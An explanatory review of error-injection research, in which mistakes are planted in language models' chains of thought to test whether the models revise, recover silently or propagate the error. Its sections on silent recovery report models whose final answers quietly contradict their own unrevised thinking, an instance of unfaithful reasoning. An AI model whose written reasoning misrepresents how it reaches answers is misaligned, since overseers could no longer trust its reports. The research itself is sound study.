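# Error-injection tests of whether language-model revision responds to actual mistakes

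## What the tests ask and how they are built

Error-injection tests are experiments in which researchers write a mistake into the reasoning of a language model and record what the model writes next. They apply to models that work through a problem in text before answering it. That text is the chain of thought: the steps, usually ordinary sentences mixed with formulas, that come before the final answer. Many language models produce a short one when a prompt asks for it. A reasoning model produces a long one by default, because its developers trained it to, either by reinforcement learning (the model generates attempts, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely) or by having it imitate the outputs of a model that had gone through such training. The definition comes from von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*

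Long chains of thought contain many passages in which the model appears to reconsider its work. For example, a model may write three lines of algebra, then "Wait", and then go over the second line again. These passages often open with words such as "Wait", "But" and "Actually", which are called revision markers. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of one reasoning model, treats "wait" and "alternatively" as common signs that the model is reconsidering what it has written.

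Much of the interest in words like "wait" goes back to *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). The company trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rewards only for a correct final answer and the required format, not for checking its work. During training, the model suddenly began using "wait" more often. The paper prints a solution in which the model breaks off its algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts again from the original equation. DeepSeek-AI took this as evidence that the model had learned to rethink.

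A model may write "wait" out of habit learned in training, not because it has noticed a mistake. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that the base model already wrote "Aha" and "wait" in answers to mathematics questions before any reinforcement learning, and that more frequent self-reflection afterwards did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced "wait" through the training histories of many open models. In 18 runs, developers applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that lacked the word. Accuracy on a set of competition problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the runs "wait" stayed below 0.05 occurrences per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Of 14 models that learned from written reasoning traces, also starting from bases without the word, 13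 picked it up. The other opened its sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead.

When a model writes "Wait", it may be responding to a mistake, or training may have taught it to write such words at certain places. Knowing where the model learned the word doesn't settle which, because a model that learned "Wait" from other people's traces may also have learned when it is appropriate. Finding out requires controlling whether the text contains a mistake, as these tests do.

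### The continuation test

The basic procedure is a continuation test, in which researchers cut a chain of thought after a chosen step and let the model continue from there. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) gives a simple example in which a girl has five apples and buys three more.

The experimenter first has the model solve the problem unaided and keeps the chain of thought only if the answer is right, because a model that had already failed the problem might give a wrong answer later regardless of the edit. The experimenter then alters one step. For example, if the step reads "She buys 3 more apples. Total = 5 + 3 = 8," the experimenter changes the 3 to a 7 and the total to 12. This is called a planted error, whereas an own error is one the model makes while generating. Finally, the experimenter deletes everything after the altered step and has the model continue from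 there as though it had written that step itself.

It matters that the model continues in the same reply. Jia and Mu point out that a model shown the whole altered chain and asked for the answer in a new message could just solve the problem again from the question.

The model may then respond with explicit revision, in which it writes that an earlier step is wrong and replaces it. For example, it may write that the problem gives 3 apples, not 7, and put the total back to 8. In silent recovery, it reaches the right answer without any written correction, writing that she has 8 apples and not mentioning the 7. In error propagation, it writes that she now has 12 apples. Jia and Mu call these three outcomes self-correction, silent bypass and error propagation. Because generation usually involves random sampling, one continuation is weak evidence of how a model responds; von Recum and Girrbach's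 group, for instance, drew eight from every altered chain.

Even in this small example, the type of mistake affects how a model can catch it. The arithmetic in "5 + 7 = 12" is correct, but the line misreports the problem, so a model can catch the mistake only by going back to the question. If the experimenter had written "5 + 3 = 9", a model could catch the mistake from the line alone.

The continuations are hard to sort. Jia and Mu first used a keyword rule that counted "wait" or "actually" as a correction, but it failed in part because some of the planted text contained such words. They then had a language model do the sorting, and tested four versions of its instructions on the 15,336 continuations that had not propagated the error. The share classed as silent recovery ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% depending only on the instructions. The difficult cases are continuations that compute with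 the correct 3 and never mention the 7. One version of the instructions counted these as corrections, but two human annotators who read 500 continuations classed such cases as silent recovery. The annotators agreed in every case on whether the error had propagated. A published rate of error propagation is therefore fairly reliable, while a rate of "self-correction" depends heavily on whether the researchers counted a continuation as a correction only if the model said that something was wrong.

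A marker can also appear without a revision. Von Recum and colleagues inserted a correct step, written by another model, into the reasoning of a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. The reasoning model generated "Wait, actually, that's correct", followed by the reason. A program that searches for "Wait" would score this as a revision, although the model revised nothing. The response is a false alarm, which is a revision or expression of doubt that follows a correct step.

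Two related tasks separately test skills that the continuation test combines. In error localization, the model receives a finished chain of thought and has to identify the first wrong step. In located-error correction, the model is told where the mistake is and only has to fix it. A model might do well at one task and badly at the other, and a failed continuation does not show which skill the model lacked.

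### Why a recovery rate is not enough

Researchers first planted mistakes in chains of thought for a different purpose. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning at all or is settled beforehand. The experiment used a 175-billion-parameter assistant model and eight multiple-choice tasks. A second model rewrote one sentence of each chain to contain a mistake, and the researchers estimated that it produced a plausible mistake at least 80% of the time. The assistant model then wrote the rest of the chain and gave an answer. In the paper's printed example, 24% of a group becomes 20%, and the model calculates 6% instead of the correct 7.2%. The options do not include 6%, and the model picks another wrong answer, 4.67%.

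Lanham and colleagues counted how often the answer changed. On their summary scale, where a higher score means that mistakes affected the answer more, algebra word problems scored 0.52 and easy school science questions 0.07. This measure suits their question, but it provides little evidence about correction, because an answer can stay the same either because the model never relied on the altered sentence or because it caught the mistake and repaired it. Later work also planted mistakes but counted something other than changed answers.

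Counting recoveries does little to show whether a model is responding to the planted errors. If it reaches the right answer after 90% of them, some of those recoveries will be silent, with no explicit revision. Even the explicit revisions may occur because the model habitually re-checks its work every few lines, whatever they contain. Some of these checks will find and fix the planted error, which is useful, but the error did not trigger them. This is a real possibility, since von Recum and colleagues found that about 15% of sentences in unaltered chains of thought already expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning.

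What is needed is the rate at which the same model revises when nothing is wrong. The experimenter makes a second copy of the chain with a harmless change, an edit that leaves the reasoning correct. In the apple problem this might be "She purchases 3 more apples. Total = 3 + 5 = 8." The quantity of interest is then

P(revision | planted error) − P(revision | harmless change),

where P(revision | planted error) is the probability that the model revises after a planted error, and the second term is the same probability after a harmless change.

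The same definition of a revision has to apply to both the copy with the planted error and the copy with the harmless change. If the experimenter counts only text that mentions the planted error, the revision rate for the harmless copy is always zero, because it has no planted error to mention, and the comparison is worthless.

A difference in percentage points is easy to read but has a defect. Going from 5% to 20% is not the same achievement as going from 45% to 60%. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for the study of human perception, offers a measure that allows for this. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, set it out for language models. Imagine that each step gives the model some amount of evidence that something is wrong, and that it responds whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the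 average evidence from bad steps and from good ones, in units of their common spread. The criterion, c, is where the threshold sits relative to the midpoint between the two averages. With H for the rate of response after errors (hits) and F for the rate after correct steps (false alarms),

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve: z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of zero means that the model revises equally often whether or not there is a mistake. A low or negative c means that it revises readily.

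The following figures are invented. They show how much the false alarms matter.

| Invented model | Revises after planted errors | Revises after harmless changes | Difference | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 45% | 15 points | 0.38 | −0.06 |
| B | 60% | 15% | 45 points | 1.29 | 0.39 |
| C | 20% | 5% | 15 points | 0.80 | 1.24 |

Most of A's revisions would have happened even without an error. C seldom revises, but when it does, the step is usually wrong (assuming equal numbers of good and bad steps). Measured by d′, C distinguishes good steps from bad ones about twice as well as A. A test with only planted errors would rank A and B as equals and C far behind.

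Real models also differ in this way. Dong and colleagues give an example from a related problem, deciding when to call an external tool. Two models had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. Kou and colleagues applied the measure to revision. They built pairs of prefixes, one correct and one with a single arithmetic error, and checked whether a marker appeared within the next two sentences. After reinforcement learning, the open model OLMo-3 wrote "wait" after 73.7% of the prefixes with an error, up from 47.1%, and after 25.4% of the correct ones, up from 19.9%. Sensitivity rose from 0.77 to 1.29, meaning the model had become better at telling errors from correct steps. The criterion fell from 0.46 to 0.01, meaning it had also become more likely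 to write "wait" whether or not there was an error.

The d′ measure assumes that the evidence follows two normal curves of equal spread, and its value depends on which errors the experimenter plants. Any model will have a higher d′ for blatant mistakes than for subtle ones, so d′ is more useful for comparing models within one experiment than for comparing results across experiments.

### Rival triggers

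Subtracting false alarms helps only if the harmless change resembles the planted error in everything but correctness, because at least five things other than an error could trigger a revision.

The simplest confound is position. A model may have learned to check its work near the end of a reasoning chain, or after every result, so the two edits being compared have to fall at the same step. Length is another confound, because a planted error that adds two sentences makes the chain longer, and a model may re-check long chains more often than short ones. Swapping one digit for another avoids both problems.

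Wording is harder to hold fixed. One of Jia and Mu's edits inserts a statement into the chain that the answer is "clearly" a certain wrong option, which they admit no model would write unprompted. If the model then rejects the statement, it may be responding to the error or only to the abrupt change of tone. Rewording can also reduce the doubt a model expresses. When von Recum and colleagues paraphrased a model's reasoning without changing its content, the model expressed less doubt from there on.

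Chat models receive text with hidden labels that mark who is speaking, and a model may also treat a mistake under the user's label differently from the same mistake under its own. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) is built around this contrast. A test that compares errors with harmless changes should therefore give both edits the same label.

The last of the five, improbable text, is the hardest to separate from error. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A planted mistake is often text the model would hardly ever have written, and the model may write "Wait" after any unlikely text, true or false. The correct step from another model that drew "Wait, actually, that's correct" fits this explanation well. A test can control for improbability by including harmless changes that are about as improbable to the model as the errors. An untouched chain, such as the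 correct prefixes that Kou and colleagues used, does not provide this control, because it differs from the altered copy in being unaltered as well as in being correct.

### Why closed models are rarely tested

These tests require writing text into the model's own reply and having the model continue from there. This takes a few lines of code with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Tsui notes that most closed models do not allow it, so the main tests in *Self-Correction Bench* use 14 open models. Von Recum and colleagues also used only open-weight models, with up to 32 billion parameters for mathematics, and Jia and Mu used models with seven to nine billion. Developers can run such tests on their own closed models, and nearly all of the researchers behind the 2023 experiments on planted mistakes worked at Anthropic, an AI company.

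## Planting one wrong step and letting the model continue

On easy arithmetic, a planted error rarely changes a model's answer, and the model rarely mentions it. Jia and Mu found this in their main experiment, a continuation test on Google's open model Gemma-2-9B. The questions came from GSM8K (school word problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (a mix of reasoning puzzles). Unaided, Gemma solved 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9% of them, respectively. The experiment used only questions that Gemma had answered correctly in at least three written steps, and produced 21,238 continuations.

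Jia and Mu altered the steps in seven ways. On GSM8K they changed a number or swapped an operator, for example plus for minus. On the other two datasets they asserted a wrong answer with great confidence, ruled out the right answer, reversed a conclusion, added a misleading analogy or contradicted a fact.

| Questions | Silent recovery | Explicit revision | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
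| MMLU | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Gemma reached the right answer after 96% of the planted errors on GSM8K, but its output mentioned a mistake after only 1.6% of them. Counting only right answers would have made it look excellent at correcting arithmetic. Jia and Mu think it solves such easy problems without relying on the altered step.

Part of the 96% may come from operator swaps that left the step's result correct. Of the 2,189 GSM8K continuations, 1,714 followed an operator swap. If a swap turns "5 + 3 = 8" into "5 − 3 = 8", a model that continues with 8 gets the right answer without having to recover from an error. Consistent with this, errors propagated more often after a changed number (8.6%) than after a swapped operator (2.6%).

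The figures for explicit revision are only partly reliable. On GSM8K, the human annotators agreed with the published labels for 98.6% of the continuations they read, so the 1.6% is probably about right. The 36.3% on MMLU is probably far too high. Across all three sets, the annotators read 119 continuations labeled "self-correction" and judged 86 of them to be silent recoveries.

The published labels come from the version of the sorting instructions that counts silently using the right value as a correction. Labels from a stricter version matched the annotators' on 84% of continuations, compared with 63% for the published version. By the stricter count, Gemma openly revised after at most 8% of all the planted errors, compared with the published figure of 27%.

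### Task difficulty and type of error

Error propagation rose steeply from GSM8K to BIG-Bench Hard, but the questions and the edits changed together. GSM8K was the easiest set and also the only one with numerical changes. Jia and Mu therefore filled in the missing combinations. They planted false statements about the answer in GSM8K solutions, and they changed numbers in solutions to multistep arithmetic, a purely arithmetical part of BIG-Bench Hard. Gemma then propagated the error at these rates:

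| Type of edit | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operator | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement in words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both types of edit caused more error propagation on harder arithmetic. On GSM8K the type of edit hardly mattered, but on multistep arithmetic a changed number did far more damage than a false statement, presumably because it corrupts the calculation itself.

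Jia and Mu also fitted a regression to 28,584 continuations and report that task difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the variation it explains, and type of edit for 0.8%. These figures overstate the role of difficulty. The regression's category for multistep arithmetic contains only numerical changes, so it cannot attribute the 46-point gap in the right-hand column to type of edit. A comparison within MMLU is more convincing, because the format and the five kinds of edit were the same across subjects. Error propagation still ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in "global facts".

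The 40.9% for BIG-Bench Hard is too high. In a random sample of 25 continuations from that set, the annotators found error propagation in 24%, compared with 44% in the published labels. The program that extracted the final answers had often picked up a stray letter "A" and scored a right answer as wrong. Even error propagation, the more dependable measure, needs checking by hand when the answers are words or option letters. Multistep arithmetic should not have this problem because its answers are whole numbers.

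Gemma almost never revised openly on multistep arithmetic, where revision was most needed. After numerical changes, about two-thirds of its continuations ended in a wrong answer, and the judge found self-correction in at most 0.6%. The size of the change made little difference. Adding one to a number led to error propagation in 68.1% of cases, and doubling the number and adding three did so in 64.5%. So the lack of open revision on GSM8K can't be explained only by Gemma not needing the altered step.

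Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, propagated more of the errors than Gemma did, with rates of 12.4% on GSM8K, 62.8% on MMLU and 65.5% on BIG-Bench Hard. A seven-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs propagated fewer, with rates of 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8%. The comparison is uneven because Jia and Mu altered the numbered solution that follows the reasoning model's long thinking passage, so the model had already worked through the problem before the planted error appeared. Its lower rates may therefore not be a benefit of reasoning training.

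### Right answers after uncorrected reasoning

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) put the error inside the thinking passage. For each problem, GPT-5 wrote the opening lines of a plausible train of thought and stopped immediately after a wrong calculation, such as "3 × 12 = 38". The model under test continued thinking from there, closed the passage and wrote its answer. The tests covered three models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs ("R1 models" below), and Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba.

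In the paper's main example, ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and their owner eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted error is "3 + 4 = 6". The 32-billion-parameter model carries the 6 forward and reaches $20 at the end of its thinking. It then solves the problem again in its answer, correctly computing 3 + 4 as 7 and the owner's earnings as $18, without mentioning that this differs from its thinking.

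On GSM8K, the R1 models gave the right answer after wrong thinking in 55% to 78% of cases, but they repaired the thinking itself in under 6%. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, they gave the right answer after wrong thinking in 41% to 59% of cases.

Qwen3-4B's thinking, by contrast, ended with the right answer in 42.7% of cases on GSM8K and 81.9% on MATH-500. Phan and colleagues call this explicit correction, but their scoring only checks whether the thinking's conclusion matches the right answer. A model could reach that answer by using the right number without mentioning the error, so some of these cases may also be silent recoveries.

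Phan and colleagues believe the R1 models detect the error internally and correct it without saying so. They also consider that the models may have memorized the answers, since GSM8K and MATH-500 are public, or may ignore the thinking and solve the problem again in the answer.

The paper includes a good check against memorization. GPT-5 rewrote the GSM8K problems with new names, settings and numbers, so a memorized answer would be wrong. The R1 models still gave right answers after wrong thinking in 69% to 72% of cases, and Qwen3-4B's rate rose from 20% to 49%.

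Their check against re-solving is much weaker. In one version they removed the question, so the model had only the corrupted thinking to work from. The 32-billion model's rate fell only from 74.0% to 66.8%, which they take as evidence against re-solving. But the thinking in their printed example still contains every number in the problem (the 16 eggs, the three for breakfast, the four for muffins and the $2 price), so a model can redo the sum from those. In another version they forced the answer to begin with "Based on my thinking above", which lowered the rate to 62.6%. In the printed example, the model writes that phrase and still adds 3 and 4 correctly.

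Another variant in the same paper suggests that the models re-solve the problem when they write the answer. Phan and colleagues closed the thinking passage straight after the planted error, which left most of the problem unsolved. The 14-billion-parameter model gave the right answer in 77.6% of cases, almost exactly its rate with full thinking (77.4%), and Qwen3-4B did so in 80.5%. These models must have done the remaining work in the answer, and they can presumably do the same when the thinking runs to a wrong conclusion. They may still detect the error internally, but they don't need to detect it to answer correctly.

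Wrong thinking that arises naturally seldom ends so well. Phan and colleagues also let the models solve the original problems without interference. The 8-billion R1 model reached a wrong conclusion in its thinking on 17.5% of GSM8K problems. On 15.6% its final answer was wrong too, and on 1.9% it was right. The paper gives the 1.9% as the recovery rate, but that is a share of all problems. As a share of the problems where there was something to recover from, it is

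1.9 / (1.9 + 15.6) ≈ 11%.

The same calculation gives about 7% for the 14-billion-parameter model, 9% for the 32-billion-parameter model and 5% for Qwen3-4B, though each figure is based on at most 0.5% of the problems. With planted errors, the corresponding rate for the 8-billion-parameter model was at least 55%.

The planted errors fell on every problem, including the many easy ones, whereas a model's own errors fall mostly on problems it finds hard. The fivefold gap therefore does not mean that models are five times better at handling planted errors than their own. Solving the problem again would produce the same gap, because a model that redoes 3 + 4 will get 7, but one that misunderstood the question while thinking will probably misunderstand it again in the answer. The gap is still a reason not to use recovery from planted arithmetic slips to predict how often a model will recover from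 its own mistakes.

### Which errors models recover from

The distinction between silent and explicit recovery is older than most reasoning models. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B on school word problems. They altered one number in each chain of thought and labelled every continuation by hand, because they could not get a language model to do it accurately. They also checked by hand that a model would get the wrong answer if it carried the altered number forward.

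All three models recovered more often when the number was off by 101 than when it was off by 1. In GPT-4 the larger error led to more explicit revision and less silent recovery. In the other two the increase was mostly silent. (Jia and Mu found almost no effect of size, but their largest change only doubled a number and added three.)

A second experiment kept the planted error and replaced ten non-numerical characters earlier in the text with random ones. Recovery rose in all three models, and explicit revision also rose in GPT-4. GPT-4's revisions therefore depended on something besides the error, perhaps on how careless the text looked. But every chain in this comparison contained an error, so the experiment cannot show whether the typos made GPT-4 better at finding mistakes or just more likely to revise whether or not there was a mistake.

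GPT-4's recovery also depended on whether the right number was still available. Yee and colleagues tested the model on three kinds of error. A copying error misstates a number that appeared earlier, for example 7 tons of grapes per acre when the question gives 5. A calculation error makes a new result wrong, and the right value appears nowhere in the text. In a propagated calculation error, the wrong result appears twice. GPT-4 recovered most often from copying errors and least often from propagated calculation errors. Explicit revision followed the same order, while silent recovery varied less.

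The examples printed in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) fit this finding. In the experiment, a model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, and a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, altered them so that the reasoning would lead to a wrong answer. The first model then finished the solution as if it had written the altered text itself. In one case, the altered text gives an overtime rate of 1.5 times normal pay. Llama 3.3 70B continues, "However, the problem states she receives 1.2 times her regular rate", and recalculates. Several other explicit corrections also restore a number from the question.

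Some of these revisions come late. In another example, a building has 15 floors with 8 apartments each, and the altered text says 6. Llama 3.3 70B uses the 6 and calculates that 67.5 apartments are occupied. It then writes that there can't be half an apartment, which leads it to go back to the question and find the 8. This revision comes several lines after the planted error, so a test that looks for a revision marker only in the next two sentences, as Kou and colleagues' does, would have missed it.

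Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B made similar corrections, though neither is a reasoning model. They reached the right answer in 43.1% and 41.8% of the altered GSM8K problems, respectively. Silver and colleagues infer that ordinary models already tend to correct errors and that reasoning training amplifies this tendency. Their scoring records only whether the final answer was right, so it can't show how often the models corrected the error explicitly.

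In a second version of the experiment, Llama 3.1 405B both wrote and altered the opening, so every model continued the same text instead of its own. This made little difference for most models. DeepSeek-R1 solved 89.3% of the GSM8K problems after its own altered openings and 87.0% after Llama's. But QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, fell from 66.4% to 24.0%.

Silver and colleagues read QwQ's continuations and concluded that it falls into its usual self-questioning only when the opening is in a familiar style. If that is right, the error alone was often not enough to make QwQ check its work. But the experiment never had QwQ continue an unaltered Llama opening, so some of the loss may come from the unfamiliar style rather than the errors.

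### Revision markers that miss the mistake

A model can stop to reconsider and still overlook what is wrong. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) planted whole passages rather than single steps. The passages were empty filler, solutions to an unrelated question, solutions to a slightly different version of the question, or wrong attempts at the right question. The wrong attempts came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, so they are closer to natural mistakes than an altered digit is. Each passage went at the start of the tested model's thinking, which could then continue to any length.

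All four kinds of passage lowered accuracy in R1 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, in the worst case by 92% of its original value. The larger models could almost always identify an irrelevant passage when asked directly, but they often continued from the same passage when it was inserted into their own thinking. When only the first tenth of an irrelevant solution was inserted, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest.

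Yang and colleagues read 30 successes and 30 failures of the 70-billion-parameter model with these short irrelevant openings. In 16 of the successes, the model wrote in its thinking that it was working on the wrong question. In nine, it recovered only in the answer that followed the thinking, much as the R1 models did with the duck eggs, and in five it got the right answer by chance. In 29 of the 30 failures, the model re-evaluated its reasoning at least once, but it checked its steps within the wrong problem and never identified the problem itself as wrong.

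They also tried to provoke a check by adding "But wait, let me think again" to the end of the planted passage. This raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points after the wrong attempts and after the full solutions to a slightly different question, but by only 2 to 13 points after the other passages. Even with the larger gains, accuracy was at most about half of what the models achieved when they solved the problems from scratch. A general instruction in the prompt to look out for mistakes had almost no effect.

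Phan and colleagues did something similar with their arithmetic errors, adding a single "Wait". On GSM8K, the share of right answers after wrong thinking fell from 74.0% to 30.3% in the 32-billion-parameter R1 model. They attribute the fall to the model now fixing the error in its thinking. Their other results support this, because appending "Wait" also raised overall accuracy. On MATH-500, the share barely changed.

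If Phan and colleagues are right about the overall GSM8K figures, the R1 models seldom corrected a planted error on their own but corrected many once the experimenter supplied a "Wait". This would mean that, on easy problems at least, the models often could correct the error but didn't start checking for it. The "Wait" did not always help. In the duck problem, the 32-billion-parameter model goes over its sums again, keeps the 6 and still ends its thinking with $20.

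### Why recovery rates differ so much

Published recovery rates on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, range from about 10% to nearly 100%. *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) covers the widest range of models, with 13 tested, several of them closed. Each model had to complete a worked solution from its first steps, once with the steps intact and once with a wrong result in one equation. The error reduced average accuracy from 96.4% to 78.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no drop, while GPT-5.2 fell from 99% to 92%, GPT-4o-mini from 98% to 73%, and the small Gemma 3 4B from 95% to 39%.

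Larger and newer models generally do better within a single study, but this does not explain the differences between studies:

| Study | Model | Right answers on GSM8K after a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Silver and colleagues | Gemma 2 27B | 12.1% |
| Aravindan and Kejriwal | Llama 3.1 8B | 61% |
| Jia and Mu | Llama 3.1 8B | 87.6% |
| Jia and Mu | Gemma 2 9B | 96.1% |

The same Llama model scores 61% in one study and 87.6% in another. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 does far worse than the 9-billion-parameter version.

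The most likely reason is that some edits matter more than others. Silver and colleagues told the editing model to make a change that would lead to a wrong answer. In the example they gave it, "60% of $5" becomes "60% more than $5", and the result changes from $3 to $8 to match. The altered text is consistent with itself, so the error can be found only by checking it against the question. An operator swap that leaves the result unchanged is at the other extreme. Nobody has yet tested one study's edits with another's procedure, so this explanation is a guess, but it shows why the hand check by Yee and colleagues was worth the effort.

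The choice of problems also contributes to the gap. Jia and Mu, like Yee and colleagues, used only problems the model had already solved, while Silver and colleagues also counted those it would have failed anyway. On GSM8K this can account for only a small part of the gap, since Gemma 2 27B solved 90.8% of the problems without interference.

Models do not always recover less often on harder questions. Jia and Mu found more error propagation on the harder sets, but in Silver and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.3 70B kept 70% of its normal accuracy on MATH-500 and only 45% on GSM8K. Most of the other models also kept more of their accuracy on the harder problems. In Phan and colleagues' test, Qwen3-4B repaired its thinking nearly twice as often on MATH-500 as on GSM8K. One possible reason is that competition problems need longer solutions, which leave more room to discover a mistake made in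 the first few lines.

For reasoning models, the measured recovery rate depends heavily on which part of the output researchers score. In Phan and colleagues' GSM8K test, the 32-billion-parameter R1 model recovered from at least 74% of the planted errors when its final answers were scored, but from fewer than 6% when only its thinking was scored.

The wording of an edit can stop a model from continuing. When Jia and Mu planted sentences such as "It is definitively the case that the answer is X" in Llama 3.1 8B's GSM8K solutions, 97.7% of the continuations were empty, apparently because the model treated the sentence as its final answer. Jia and Mu counted these empty continuations as error propagation but left them out of their headline figures.

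How the text is presented to the model may also matter. In one of Aravindan and Kejriwal's examples, Gemini 3 Flash corrects the error with a note that "the partial solution had a typo". It evidently treated the steps as somebody else's work, which may be easier to criticize than its own.

Finally, an edit can lower accuracy without introducing a mistake. Aravindan and Kejriwal also rewrote correct steps in different units, for example 240 minutes as 14,400 seconds. The reasoning remained valid, yet even the largest models lost 20% to 30% of their accuracy. The final answer alone, right or wrong, therefore doesn't prove whether the model found an error or followed it.

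## Comparing mistakes with harmless changes and injected doubt

Reasoning models express more doubt after a planted error than in undisturbed reasoning. Correct text from another model also increases their doubt, but by less. Von Recum and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They chose 600 competition mathematics problems, 231 science questions and 326 logic puzzles that all the models had solved unaided. They cut each model's chain of thought at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, made one of seven edits and let the same model continue.

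| Edit | What the researchers put into the chain |
|---|---|
| Correct step | The next step of the solution |
| Paraphrase | The whole chain so far, in different words |
| Random characters | Random characters scattered through the last step until they make up a third of it |
| Wikipedia text | A paragraph on some other subject, in place of the last step |
| Wrong step | A plausible but mistaken next step |
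| False fact | An invented mathematical statement |
| Unrelated reasoning | The first sentence of a chain of thought on another topic, in place of the last step |

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model from Alibaba, wrote all the edits except the random characters and the Wikipedia text. The correct step and the wrong step were therefore written by the same model, and they also come at the same place and carry the same label. Both have a similar form because their instructions asked for a single step beginning with a phrase such as "I need to". These similarities make them the most useful pair for telling whether a model responds to the mistake itself.

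To measure doubt, the researchers had the chat model read each of the next 20 sentences and judge whether the sentence indicated that the earlier reasoning contained errors or irrelevant information. In unedited chains, the model answered yes for 15.3% of sentences. This share rose immediately after every kind of edit except the paraphrase. The rise was smallest after a correct step and much larger after noise, irrelevant text and false mathematics. The share returned to the baseline within about five sentences.

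Much of this doubt is a sensible response to something other than a mistake. For example, a model that rejects a paragraph about American history in an algebra problem is responding to its irrelevance rather than to a mathematical error. The difference in results between the wrong and correct steps is better evidence that models respond to errors, though both the edits and the measurement have flaws.

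The supposedly wrong steps were not always wrong. In the paper's main example, the problem asks for a two-digit number that, with a 5 placed in front of it, becomes 12 less than nine times the original. The printed "wrong" step states that the new number is 500 plus the original, and that this is 12 less than nine times the original. That is a correct reading of the problem:

500 + N = 9N − 12, so N = 64.

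The number 564 is indeed 12 less than 576. If many of the wrong steps were like this one, the experiment underestimates how much more doubt a real mistake causes.

The baseline is also less certain than it looks. In a check on 400 sentences, the classifier caught 199 of the 200 doubtful ones but also flagged 24 of the 200 ordinary ones, or 12%. If it made mistakes at that rate throughout, the true share of doubtful sentences in unedited reasoning would be only about

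(0.153 − 0.12) / (0.995 − 0.12) ≈ 4%.

The classifier's error rate evidently varies, since it flagged only about 7% of sentences in paraphrased text. But two of the ten largest groups of "doubtful" sentences are plain mathematics, such as "If m = n, then gcd(m, n) = m," so the 15% is best treated as an upper limit.

### From the first doubt to a decision

A model's first expression of doubt can look the same whether the inserted text is right or wrong. On the two-digit problem, the 14-billion-parameter R1 model responded to a correct inserted step with "Wait, actually, that's correct", and it continued after testing the step on an example. After a false fact about multiplying by nine, it also wrote "Wait", but it rejected the statement and went back to the wording of the problem.

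The word "Wait" marks the first doubt in both cases, and only the words after it show whether the model kept the step. The response to the correct step is a false alarm, but it did little harm because the model checked the step and kept it.

Final accuracy is a weak measure of this process. When the edit came 10% of the way into a mathematics solution, the 14-billion-parameter R1 model answered correctly in 99.0% of continuations after a correct step and 98.8% after a wrong one. The change in the length of the reasoning is more informative. The table shows this change for six of the nine models, relative to the original chains and excluding the inserted text.

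| Model | Correct step | Wrong step | Random characters | Wikipedia text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 8B | +5% | +20% | +18% | +57% | −61% |
| R1 14B | +1% | +10% | +6% | +54% | −62% |
| R1 32B | +5% | +14% | +10% | +159% | −35% |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | +6% | +9% | +7% | +53% | −22% |
| QwQ-32B | +8% | +16% | +6% | +167% | −44% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | +404% | +390% | +502% | +625% | +331% |

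In eight of the nine models, a wrong step lengthened the reasoning more than a correct one did, by 3 to 18 percentage points. The exception was Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, which wrote four to seven times as much after every edit. For the other models, the difference suggests that the mistake itself caused additional reasoning. Some of that reasoning may have followed the wrong step before the model turned back, so the difference does not measure checking alone.

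The irrelevant Wikipedia paragraph lengthened the reasoning more than a wrong step did in all nine models, and by about ten times as much in QwQ-32B. It also reduced accuracy more. QwQ-32B answered correctly in about 99% of continuations after a wrong step in a mathematics solution, but in only 77% to 85% after the Wikipedia text. The accuracy of EXAONE-Deep-32B, a reasoning model from the South Korean company LG, fell to 48.7% after a single unrelated sentence was placed early in its reasoning. Yet both models still answered correctly 99.1% of the time after five wrong steps in a logic puzzle, separated by paragraphs of their own reasoning.

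### Improbable text as the trigger

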